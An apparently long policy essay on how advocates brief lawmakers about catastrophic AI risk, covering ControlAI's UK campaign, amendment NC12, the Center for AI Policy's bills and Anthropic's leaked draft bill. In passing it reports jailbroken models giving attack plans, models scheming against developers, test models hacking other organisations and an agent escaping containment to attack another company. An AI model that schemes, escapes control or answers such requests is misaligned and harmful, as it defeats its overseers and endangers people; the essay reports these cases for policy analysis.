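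Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law as of August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without the subject's consent. The tracker covers selected topics, and Congress also passes smaller AI measures in the annual defence bill. The senators' roadmap had supported considering legislation on such images. But Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act* credits the law's passage to stories like that of Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate used AI to make nude images of her. Just under a year after she testified, the House passed the bill 409 to 2. Members could understand the harm at once and had a specific bill to vote for, whereas catastrophic AI risk has no witness like Berry.

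The forums and other efforts may still have spread interest in AI. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 100 members had joined the House or Senate AI caucus, but Congress had not yet addressed most of its AI task forces' recommendations. This record makes it hard to believe that hearing from experts is enough to produce a law, though it doesn't prove that education fails, because an election interrupted the work and nobody knows what Congress would have done without the forums.

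### What House members lacked in April 2026

Rep. Eric Burlison's office announced the House roundtable of 16 April 2026 as a discussion of economic growth, industry and national defence (*Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity*, 2026), but lawmakers themselves raised the possibility of catastrophe. According to the Office of Rep. Min, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members that he didn't think AI would kill us. He still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously, because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work."

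Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, was more worried about Congress. He had no faith that it would put common-sense guardrails in place, and he imagined a crisis ten years later.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026) describes a closed-door demonstration, open to every House member, six days after the roundtable. Government-backed researchers let members try AI models that no longer had their built-in safety guardrails. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chair, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. The researchers had also asked for a plan to attack that summer's celebrations of America's 250th birthday. An ordinary model refused, but a modified one gave step-by-step instructions.

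Members left the demonstration frightened, and August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called for guardrails. His reaction was understandable, but somebody had removed the guardrails from the models he had just seen. A law requiring developers to add guardrails would not, by itself, stop anyone from downloading a model and removing them. The demonstration may have convinced members that the danger was real, but they would need to understand what causes the danger to choose a remedy.

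Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, said after the demonstration that "Congress is light years behind", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings on their new models and their implications for cybersecurity. Garbarino said that such meetings help ensure Congress is "asking the right questions". But they also leave officials dependent for their understanding on companies that have a stake in what Congress does next, even if they request nothing.

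Some members were still looking for information in August. In a letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026), they urged Speaker Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that models being tested had hacked other organisations. The members quoted in these accounts mostly wanted to know more or doubted that Congress could keep up, and none complained of having no bill to support.

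### Awareness without an action

Critics of awareness-raising worry about pessimism like Frost's. Someone who learns of a terrible danger but is given nothing to do about it may stop thinking about it or decide that nothing can help. Research on fear messages gives some reason to expect this, as does the relief of the staffers Orpheus met in 2023. In the Senate, the urgency of the forums had faded by the end of the following year.

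Awareness can also push officials in a direction the briefer never intended. At the April roundtable, Burlison asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies. Another speaker, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country might lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security concerns. The more powerful AI sounds, the more some officials will want their country to have it first, and a briefer who makes no specific request leaves them to draw that conclusion.

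Defenders of awareness-raising reply that too few officials believe the danger is real and will spend time and favours on reducing it. Proposals are plentiful, and even popular ones stall. Experts have long wanted companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the White House endorsed screening in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but a year later no federal law required it. ControlAI lists lawmakers' lack of awareness among its main bottlenecks. If this is right, another model bill would add little, while a newly convinced committee chair could rescue an existing one. Most people who make this argument would still give officials something to do, but they would borrow an existing proposal and put their effort into explaining why it matters.

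Their reply assumes that understanding leads to the will to act. Pielke calls a similar assumption the linear model, in which people first agree on the science, then reach a political consensus, and then act. According to the New Atlantis review, he thinks this works when people share values and have few options, and breaks down otherwise. A warning is enough when a tornado is approaching, because everyone wants to survive, but biology can't settle the argument over abortion. People who fear extinction from AI tend to see it as being like the tornado, while many officials see a dispute over growth, jobs and competition with China in which safety is only one concern. Pielke also notes that politicians like to fund research because it lets them put off a difficult decision, and educational forums could serve the same purpose.

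A staffer who thinks ChatGPT is only good for chicken recipes needs an explanation first. A senator who accepts that AI might kill most people but still won't support any bill needs something else, perhaps pressure from constituents or a colleague willing to go first. A briefer can often tell them apart by asking what the official would support if the danger turned out to be real. An official who doesn't know needs to hear more about the problem, but one who explains why nothing can pass probably doesn't.

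## What happened when briefers asked only for a public stance?

ControlAI's British campaign falls between raising awareness and handing over a bill. Its advisers tell parliamentarians plainly that AI could cause human extinction, then ask them to sign the campaign's four-sentence statement. Under its wider strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, the group wants to inform everyone who matters in a democracy, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position on superintelligence.

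ControlAI's briefing campaign on catastrophic AI risk is the best documented, because signatures are easy to count. But nearly all the numbers come from the group itself or people close to it.

### From a cold email to a signature

García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians already interested in AI. This was slow and reached few people, so the advisers turned to cold emails and kept writing to anyone who didn't answer. Nobody got angry about the reminders, and some people were grateful.

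A briefer who opens by saying that AI might wipe out humanity has to prove it, and a parliamentarian has little reason to take a campaigner's word. García Martínez instead presents the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 with its list of signers, and watches the parliamentarian read the names. They can then discuss why the signers are worried. One reason is that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and don't really understand how the resulting systems work.

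Some parliamentarians suspect company heads of exaggerating the danger to attract investors. The briefer can answer that Hinton quit Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees of AI companies were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. One parliamentarian was sure a company's board would stop anything too dangerous. García Martínez recommends answering such claims by asking whether boards always prevent harm.

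The statement's wording makes it easier to sign. Besides the warning, it praises specialised AI for its uses in science and medicine. Its only request is that the government keep an existing promise to regulate, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing a Labour government. Even so, people had told ControlAI that lawmakers would never support wording this strong.

Once someone has signed, the advisers ask them for a public statement in their own words, and then for action in Parliament, such as a debate or an amendment.

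### Is persuasion the easy part?

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, divides the work into four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. He considers persuasion the easiest, because lawmakers want to stay alive like everyone else, and the other three the bottlenecks. Most politicians have never heard of superintelligence, and an ordinary MP who becomes worried has little power alone, so the briefer must find something useful for that particular MP to do.

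Alfour thinks most AI policy groups wrongly assumed that politicians would reject any talk of extinction, and so discussed nearer-term problems to protect their respectability. In early 2026 Alfour named this avoidance "the Spectre" and described it as a habit of the whole AI safety community. Someone who fears extinction can always find a defensible alternative to saying so in public, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, joining a company's safety team or funding a think tank that seldom mentions the subject.

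The campaign supports part of this argument. About half of the parliamentarians who had not yet signed did so after a meeting, so talk of extinction clearly did not put them off. But people who accept a 45-minute meeting about the dangers of AI are probably more open to the message than their colleagues, and about half of them still didn't sign. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that persuasion happens on its own.

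Alfour's criticism of other people's work is less convincing. García Martínez uses an experiment by Apollo Research to show parliamentarians that AI systems might escape control. Apollo tests models for dangerous behaviour and found some capable of scheming against their developers' intentions. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who signed the statement, also drew on Apollo's experiments in a speech about superintelligence. If the people who ran those tests had all briefed politicians instead, ControlAI would have had less evidence to show them.

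### The numbers so far

By mid-May 2025 ControlAI had briefed over 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed. Just over a third of those briefed were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The number of signatories passed 100 that December, as California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reports.

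*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, published by lgonza and a co-author in May 2026, gives the most detailed figures. It reports 125 signatories by 5 May. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the other legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians it met who had not already signed did so after a meeting.

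About three advisers did this work over sixteen months, or four adviser-years. They gained roughly 31 signatories per adviser-year, about 12 of them MPs. lgonza and the co-author count from December 2024, but García Martínez's later count of briefings begins three months earlier, in September. Including those months lowers the figure to about 26 signatories per adviser-year.

Not all of these people signed because of a briefing. If 48.5% of those attending the 160 meetings signed as a result, that accounts for about 78 signatures and leaves more than 40 from people who signed by email or before their meeting began. lgonza and the co-author attribute five to ten signatures to constituents' emails. So perhaps a third of the signatories agreed without first hearing an explanation, and the total doesn't measure how many parliamentarians understand the danger.

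Growth also seems to have slowed. The campaign took about a year to reach 100 names and five months to add the next 25. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at "more than 125" in late July 2026. The advisers may have run short of willing parliamentarians or spent the time asking existing supporters to do more.

In Canada, one staff member with no previous policy experience met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI's staff and outside experts then testified about superintelligence at parliamentary hearings. The Canadian statement is bolder than the British one. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, it calls for negotiating an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. The signatories include Liberal and Conservative MPs,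 several senators and a Bloc Québécois MP who signed on behalf of the party's MPs. So lawmakers will sometimes sign a specific policy as well as a warning, at least when the policy is only one sentence long.

In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staffers in more than 90 offices, also in about nine months. Andrea (2026), a summary of ControlAI's impact report, reports 279 lawmakers briefed across all countries by March 2026. The American figures can't be compared with British signatures because they count meetings, which commit nobody to anything. ControlAI opposes measures that it thinks don't reduce the extinction risk, but in July 2026 the Office of Congressman Lieu listed it among the supporters of a House bill for an AI kill switch.

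### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others in the UK to find out whether 125 signatures is a lot. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They declare this as an obvious potential conflict of interest, and they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on their draft. They conclude that ControlAI's recruitment was at or near the top of the nine campaigns, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign.

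Three of the eight campaigns recorded support from members of Parliament (MPs) in a way that allows a rough calculation. Zero Hour seeks backing for a climate and nature bill. The People's Pledge called for a referendum on EU membership. The Big Ask, by Friends of the Earth, wanted a binding climate law, and its count comes from an early day motion, a kind of petition among MPs. The last two columns below show the number of signatures divided by the time parliamentary staff spent on each campaign.

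| Campaign | Signatories | Of whom MPs | Duration | Parliamentary staff | Signatories per staff-year | MPs per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | about 46 | 16 months | about 3 | 31 | 12 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 192 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 | 17–35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 | 6–12 |

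ControlAI does well if every signatory counts equally, but Zero Hour and the People's Pledge both recruited MPs faster per staff member. This ranking is rough, because the staff numbers are estimates and Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs. The other five campaigns are harder to compare. One collected pledges from voters, another from local councillors, and a third built up its total over forty years.

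A fair comparison should allow for how new ControlAI's subject was. Zero Hour started after Parliament had passed a climate law, adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. When the People's Pledge began, polls already showed 61% of the public in favour of a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts, and few politicians had heard of the danger it was warning about. The raw numbers probably understate how hard it was to get dozens of MPs to take a public stance.

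But a campaign can recruit slowly and still see policy change. The Big Ask has the lowest rate in the table, yet the government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the launch, and Parliament passed it in 2008. Around 200,000 people had written to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition.

Comparisons of this kind can't show what the briefings caused, because ControlAI had no control group of similar parliamentarians whom it deliberately left alone or only emailed. Some signatories might have reached the same view from the news. lgonza and the co-author also chose the eight campaigns themselves. They recommend that donors give ControlAI more money, but this depends on a link between signatures and safety that they didn't measure.

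### From the statement to amendment NC12

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates that ControlAI credits to its campaign, one on the risk of extinction from AI and the other on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence, but neither debate could change the law.

The campaign's next step was an amendment to a government bill on cybersecurity. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help and tabled it on 18 March. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists eleven other sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, Lake from Plaid Cymru and an independent.

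NC12 would have let the government make regulations giving a senior minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them. The minister would first need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- somebody or something had compromised an important computer network
- an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this
- the result could be catastrophic, through large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life on a large scale

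Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to explain it to Parliament and seek a debate. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and rehearse for emergencies. Breaking these rules would be a crime. If officials closed a site or switched off its systems to enforce the rules, the operator could ask the High Court for relief.

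Superintelligence appears only near the end, in a duty to report every six months on what might cause such an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says this passage could be the first definition of superintelligence in any law, but the wording is looser than a definition. It describes AI that can compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability, including "systems described as ...".

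The amendment also has a gap that the campaign statement could not have revealed. It covers AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services, so an experimental model still inside a company seems to fall outside it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Two MPs can agree that superintelligence threatens national security and still disagree about whether a shutdown power should cover systems like that agent.

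Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists NC12 among many proposals grouped for debate in the Commons on 16 June. MPs voted on only three amendments that day and rejected them all, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. NC12 was not one of them, and the bill passed without it. The bill then went to the Lords, where peers were still proposing changes in August, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Baroness Kidron, another supporter of the campaign, proposed one about which data centres the bill should cover.

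### How much is a signature worth?

When Alfour presented the campaign as proof that the direct approach works, one critic counted only 35 of the 650 MPs among the 112 names then on the list. The rest were peers or members of the smaller legislatures. Since 33 MPs had signed a recent early day motion on another AI subject, the critic suspected that a few dozen MPs would sign almost anything hostile to AI.

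The critic also picked five MPs from the list and searched for what they had said about AI. Lake had given his speech on superintelligence, but even he did not seem to treat AI as a main concern. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or comments on subjects such as deepfakes and the effect of data centres on the climate. The critic doubted that any MP ranked an AI takeover among their top five issues, and was unimpressed by two debates in the Lords, which discusses several subjects every working day.

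Another reader objected that signing a vague statement is different from passing a costly law. Information may be enough to get lawmakers to sign a statement, since they give up little by signing. But a law that stops companies from making a lot of money will meet organised resistance, so lawmakers would have to be convinced of the whole argument before they would fight for it. On this view, ControlAI found lawmakers easy to persuade because it asked them only for a public statement.

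Alfour first replied that the critics had missed the point. Experts had said that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or binding regulation, and over a hundred signatures proved them wrong. This is fair, but it doesn't support the larger claim that other groups should drop what they are doing. Alfour also denied that the campaign stops at signatures. Its aim is a series of public acts that anyone can check, each more difficult and important than the last.

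One test of that reply is how many signatories went on to take a further step. In spring 2026, when the British list had about 120 names, ControlAI had recorded 21 public declarations about extinction or preventing superintelligence by lawmakers it had briefed, so at most about one signatory in six had made one. Only twelve MPs, including Sobel, put their names to NC12.

In September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. A ban is a much bigger request of the government than the original statement was, so this is the best evidence that a modest first request can lead to a bolder one. But the signatories still only gave their names, and the letter followed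 a summer of alarming news about AI and a change of prime minister.

A few supporters have done much more. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argued for a ban in a commentary published by RUSI, a defence think tank, on the grounds that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control (Browne, 2026). Lake, the MP whose commitment the critic had questioned, secured a debate on 19 November, which Davies (2026) describes as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI.

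The campaign may have been most useful for finding these people. ControlAI's long list seems to include only a small group of them, much like the few committed staffers Orpheus valued most in Washington. A briefer can't easily predict who will turn out to be like Sobel or Lake, but asking everyone for a signature is a way to look for them that takes little effort.

However, most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers and peers, while ministers largely decide which bills get enough time to pass. The government has said Sobel's ban is not the right approach. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 recorded meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI.

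## What happens when briefers hand over a written bill?

ControlAI helped write an amendment only after it had collected more than a hundred signatures. The Center for AI Policy, in Washington, started with a bill instead. It published the full text in April 2024, less than a year after opening, and offered all or part of it to any congressional office that wanted it.

A briefer with a bill can answer a staffer's questions about who would enforce a rule, against whom and at what cost. But anyone who handles the bill afterwards can change it.

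### From the first draft to a vote

A bill's author decides everything in the draft, from which companies it covers to the penalty for a violation, until a sponsor takes it on. The sponsor may then cut a section, raise a threshold or wait for a better moment. Most offices want to back only a bill with a good chance of passing, according to Green-Lowe, and staffers often asked the Center what some other group thought of its policy. An author who has already talked to likely opponents can answer that question.

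Some sponsors keep most of the text. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a legal advocacy group, released a model bill on online civil rights in December 2023, and Senator Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in September 2024. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a report by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, compared the two. The sentences matched almost one for one and in the same order, but Markey's bill left out an entire title on data security. The Lawyers' Committee endorsed his bill despite the omission.

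Members normally send a draft to their chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers check how it fits with existing law and put it into the proper form. These lawyers work for Congress, so an outside author can reach them only through the sponsor's staff. They will fix the formatting, but they can't make policy choices that the author left open. Unclear passages can still get through. Pham and colleagues found three definitions in the AI Civil Rights Act that referred to one another in a circle. Some circular definitions need only a small clarification, but others create a loophole.

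After a bill is introduced, it goes to whichever committee handles its subject. The author can influence this slightly, because the agency named in the text can affect which committee gets the bill. Most bills go no further. If the committee takes one up, members can amend any line or replace the entire text. At this stage the author can only send objections, look for a member willing to offer an amendment, and testify if the committee asks.

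A bill's provisions can be reused in other legislation even if the bill itself doesn't pass. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a House draft from June 2026 that took in provisions from several bipartisan bills, on subjects from whistleblowers to energy use in data centres. One of them would give a permanent legal basis to CAISI, the government centre that evaluates AI systems. An author who cares more about content than credit could call that a success, but the new bill may also contain provisions the author dislikes. The House draft also included preemption, meaning federal law would override state law, and it might have nullified three state laws on frontier developers.

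### The Center for AI Policy's two bills

The Center started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It averaged about six full-time staff over the next two years and held 406 meetings with congressional offices. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) presents its first bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which had five main parts:

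- permits for advanced AI
- monitoring of the hardware used to build it
- changes to civil liability
- a new government office
- emergency powers

The parts depended on one another. The office would learn from reports on chip sales who was building large computer clusters, and special hiring rules would let it pay people who could interpret the reports. Liability would give companies a reason to act on dangers the government didn't know about. If a model developer, the maker of a plug-in and a user all contributed to a disaster, victims could sue any of them, so a developer couldn't shift the blame to a partner with no money. The emergency powers covered AI systems that were already causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

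Green-Lowe wanted the government to be able to impose a pause in AI development, but wasn't asking for one. In 2025 the government had no list of the country's data centres. It would have had to hire experts and agree on standards before it could tell anyone to stop, and Green-Lowe expected those preparations to take months.

Because of this design, the offer of "part or all" of the bill gave sponsors less choice than it seemed to. A sponsor who took only the chip reports would create data with nobody to read it. One who kept the new office but dropped its hiring rules might get a regulator that couldn't assess an audit. A briefer who invites policymakers to choose from a long bill should probably say which parts are useless alone.

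Staffers also asked a more basic question about which Cabinet department would run the new office. The Center hadn't decided, so its staff had to study how the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised. The obvious candidate was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of Commerce and already worked on AI. But the institute doesn't regulate anyone, and the Center learned that it didn't want to host enforcement. Green-Lowe doubted that reading academic papers would have revealed this. The Center decided that Commerce would need a new regulatory office, the same solution that Senator Romney proposed in December 2024. Anthropic's 2026 draft also gave Commerce the central role. These similarities don't prove that anyone copied the Center, but they suggest that the staffers' question led to a workable answer.

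The second bill, which the Center wrote a year later with Republicans in mind, relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law.

Green-Lowe also chose audits because of how staffers reacted. They responded to talk of banning superintelligence with blank stares and soon ended the meeting, but invited briefers back to meet more senior people after hearing about compulsory audits. ControlAI has since found American offices willing to hear about a ban, though public concern had grown by then.

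### What Congress took up

In a May 2025 account of the Center's achievements, Green-Lowe mentions no member who introduced the whole bill. Three congressional offices did accept the Center's edits to their own AI bills. Green-Lowe says edits of this kind would have strengthened a safety office, protected its officials' financial independence, or moved new powers to an agency able to use them. Green-Lowe followed Washington etiquette and didn't name the offices, so outsiders can't judge how much the edits mattered. None of the three bills passed, though that Congress passed very little.

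The Center also endorsed about a dozen bills written by other people. One, the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, would have spent $5 million on ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. The Center was the only organisation listed as endorsing it. Several offices invited proposals for the annual defence and funding bills, which Congress has to pass, and the Center sent in fifteen.

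The most useful result of the model bill may therefore have been the skill the Center gained by writing it. People who have argued for months over which department should enforce a rule can quickly spot a weak enforcement clause in somebody else's bill. If so, writing a bill can be worthwhile even for a briefer who never finds a sponsor, though preparing a few pages carefully might teach much the same lessons for less money.

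The Center then ran out of money. In 2024 several donors had promised six-figure sums after a single half-hour call. In 2025 Green-Lowe approached eight funders, including Open Philanthropy, and got nothing. The funders offered no specific criticism of the work. Some preferred other projects, and some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer. A reader who worked in government relations suspected that press coverage linking safety groups to their wealthy backers had made donors nervous. By May the Center had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month, and it closed later that year.

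Green-Lowe had wanted the bill to be ready for a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. One had opened in the spring of 2023, when warnings from Bengio and Altman alarmed Congress, and Green-Lowe thinks the movement wasted it because it had neither a concrete policy nor lobbyists to promote one. Another seems to have opened in the summer of 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, but by then the Center no longer existed. A bill can stay on a website for years, but using it when a window opens takes people who know the committee staff and can explain why a clause is there, and their salaries have to be funded until then.

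### Orphaned policies

Drawing on this work, Green-Lowe argued that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, so researchers kept publishing ideas that nobody took to a decision-maker. Green-Lowe called these "orphaned policies" and listed eleven. In 2020, for example, the research group GovAI proposed that AI companies promise in advance to share most of any enormous profits with humanity. It suggested brackets like those of an income tax, but nobody wrote the clause for a company's charter. Other researchers wanted the government to promise not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for meeting to agree on safety standards, but nobody had drafted a letter making that promise or sent it to the official who would have to sign it.

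Green-Lowe's remedy is to write the actual document. A useful bill can be three pages long, and writing one forces its author to decide who does what. The proposal "The government could require owners of advanced chips to register them" doesn't specify who keeps the register. In Green-Lowe's version, the Department of Energy hires three full-time staff to collect yearly reports on the location of every Nvidia A100 and H100 chip.

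One reader replied that most ideas should never reach this stage. A few policies probably account for most of the possible benefit, and some that look promising may prove impractical or harmful, so people should discard ideas at every step. The reader, who said they were not a policy professional, quickly reviewed the list and judged three ideas clearly good: the promise on competition law, an international crisis hotline and the monitoring of computing power. The reader thought the profit-sharing clause was good but not urgent, and that compulsory insurance might do harm because insured companies could become careless.

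Green-Lowe agreed that there should be five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but objected to spending five or ten times as long thinking up ideas as drafting them, with no process for choosing the best. So the disagreement was mainly about when to stop comparing ideas and start drafting.

Drafting a bill can help briefers discard bad ideas. One of the Center's founders strongly favoured compulsory insurance, but the Center never worked out how much cover a developer should carry, how large the deductible could be or which harms the policy would include. Anyone drafting a bill has to answer these questions, which a paper praising insurance can skip. A bad draft does little damage until its author gives it to an office that can't spot the flaw, so briefers should probably draft more bills than they hand over. Precise wording can also become outdated. Nvidia has since replaced both chips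 in Green-Lowe's example with faster ones, so a register that named only those two would now miss the most powerful machines.

### Do bills from outside pass more often?

The best figures on bills written by outsiders come from California, which is unusual in recording them. If a person or organisation writes a bill and finds a legislator to carry it, the official analysis may list the outsider as the bill's sponsor. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, used these analyses to study bills from 1993 to 2014. Outside sponsors appeared on 40% of the bills introduced and on more than 60% of those that became law.

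An invented example shows the size of this gap. Suppose legislators introduce 1,000 bills, 400 of them sponsored by outsiders, and pass 400 in total. If sponsored bills make up exactly 60% of those passed, that is 240 bills. So 60% of the sponsored bills became law, compared with 160 of the other 600, or about 27%. With these shares, sponsored bills pass at least 2.25 times as often as the others, however many bills pass in total.

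This doesn't prove that legislators should get finished text, because groups choose which bills to write. An organisation with two lobbyists won't spend a year on a bill it expects to fail, and it will look for a legislator who sits on the right committee and gets on with the chair. Many sponsored bills are probably small fixes that a profession or a local government wants and hardly anyone opposes, and these would often pass whoever wrote them.

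Kroeger tried to address this by matching, or comparing sponsored bills with others that were similar in measurable ways. The link between sponsorship and passage remained. That rules out some simple explanations, but matching can't adjust for factors nobody recorded, such as how many powerful people privately disliked a bill.

Besides drafting bills, outside sponsors often find witnesses, count votes and negotiate with opponents, so the higher success rate could come from this work rather than from the text. A briefer who only hands over a bill shouldn't expect the same result. To isolate the effect of drafting, a researcher would have to randomly assign legislators to receive either a finished bill or only the idea, then give both groups the same help.

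Kroeger also found that legislators use fewer outside bills as they gain experience. This fits the theory of lobbying as free labour, since newcomers have the most to gain from someone else's drafting. New members may therefore be the most open to a complete bill, though they usually have less power to advance it. Experienced members may prefer a page of good arguments and draft the bill with their staff.

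It is hard to say how far this applies to a federal bill on catastrophic AI risk. Congress passes far fewer laws than California's legislature, which passes many every year on ordinary state business, and some of the richest companies in the world would have a stake in an AI bill.

### Workday's model bill

When outsiders draft a bill, people often ask who wrote it. Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing staff, promoted a model bill on AI to state legislators. In 2024 the news site The Record found language closely matching the model in bills in six states. James Maroney, the senator behind Connecticut's bill, said that Workday executives had sent him their model and that he had considered its ideas.

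Pham and colleagues later searched for the same text in a much larger collection of 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They counted a bill as highly similar if it had a match of 80% or more for at least ten sentences of the model bill, each at least ten words long. Three state bills in 2023, five in 2024 and one in early 2025 were highly similar to Workday's model bill, and no federal bills were.

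The Connecticut bill fell below this threshold, although The Record had described key passages as nearly identical to Workday's. Pham and colleagues looked only at the latest version of each bill, and Maroney had said that his was still changing, so later edits may have removed some of the borrowed wording. A threshold of ten shared sentences is also a crude measure of influence, because one copied definition can decide whether a law covers a company.

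The same search found twelve bills that resembled the Lawyers' Committee model and four that resembled one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. Together the three models account for at most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or about 1.4%. Kroeger's 40% shows that outsiders can write a large share of a legislature's bills, but templates copied nearly word for word from state to state seem much rarer, at least for AI.

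Once people knew about Workday's role, opponents used its name against the text. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, lists the "Workday Bills" under "Bad Legislation to be aware of" in its guide *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026). Pham and colleagues think that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed to the decline in 2025. The ACLU isn't neutral, since it had endorsed the bill based on the rival civil rights model. The CWA also promotes its own model legislation, so it objects to a company writing a bill that would regulate that company, not to outside drafting in general.

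An author can't fully control where a text goes either. Workday told The Record that it hadn't lobbied on AI in Rhode Island or Illinois, two of the six states. Legislators there may have copied from colleagues elsewhere.

### Anthropic's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had been showing to congressional offices. The company had promoted the bill's ideas for months in a public framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, said policymakers had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill. Orpheus heard the same request in 2023.

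The reaction was fierce. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that critics considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House that July. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's reply at length and disputes most of it. The main arguments were these:

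| Subject | Anthropic's draft | Criticism | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department must convince a federal court that the risk is foreseeable and imminent | The court must consider the harm done by blocking, but the draft omits the harm of failing to block | The power needs protection against abuse, but the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody uses it |
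| Size of the danger | Over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people dead or seriously injured | Too high | The figures come from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider them |
| Evaluators | They register with Commerce, and developers may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result | Without licences or standards, they will compete to offer the least demanding audit | States should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators |
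| State law | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Removes state rules without a strong federal replacement | The wording was "not precise enough" and will change |

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With many state laws gone, only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. But Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, AI that escapes containment and automated AI research.

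Most of this criticism would be just as strong if a university had written the draft, including the objection that a court would hear about only one side of a decision. But the critics also drew conclusions about motive. Hashim thought business interests had won out over safety, and pointed out that the executive branch had recently targeted Anthropic, which might explain a wish to limit the government's power to block models. Cimino's reply about abuse is fair, since a government could use that power to punish a company it disliked. Mowshowitz takes that danger seriously but would still let officials stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible.

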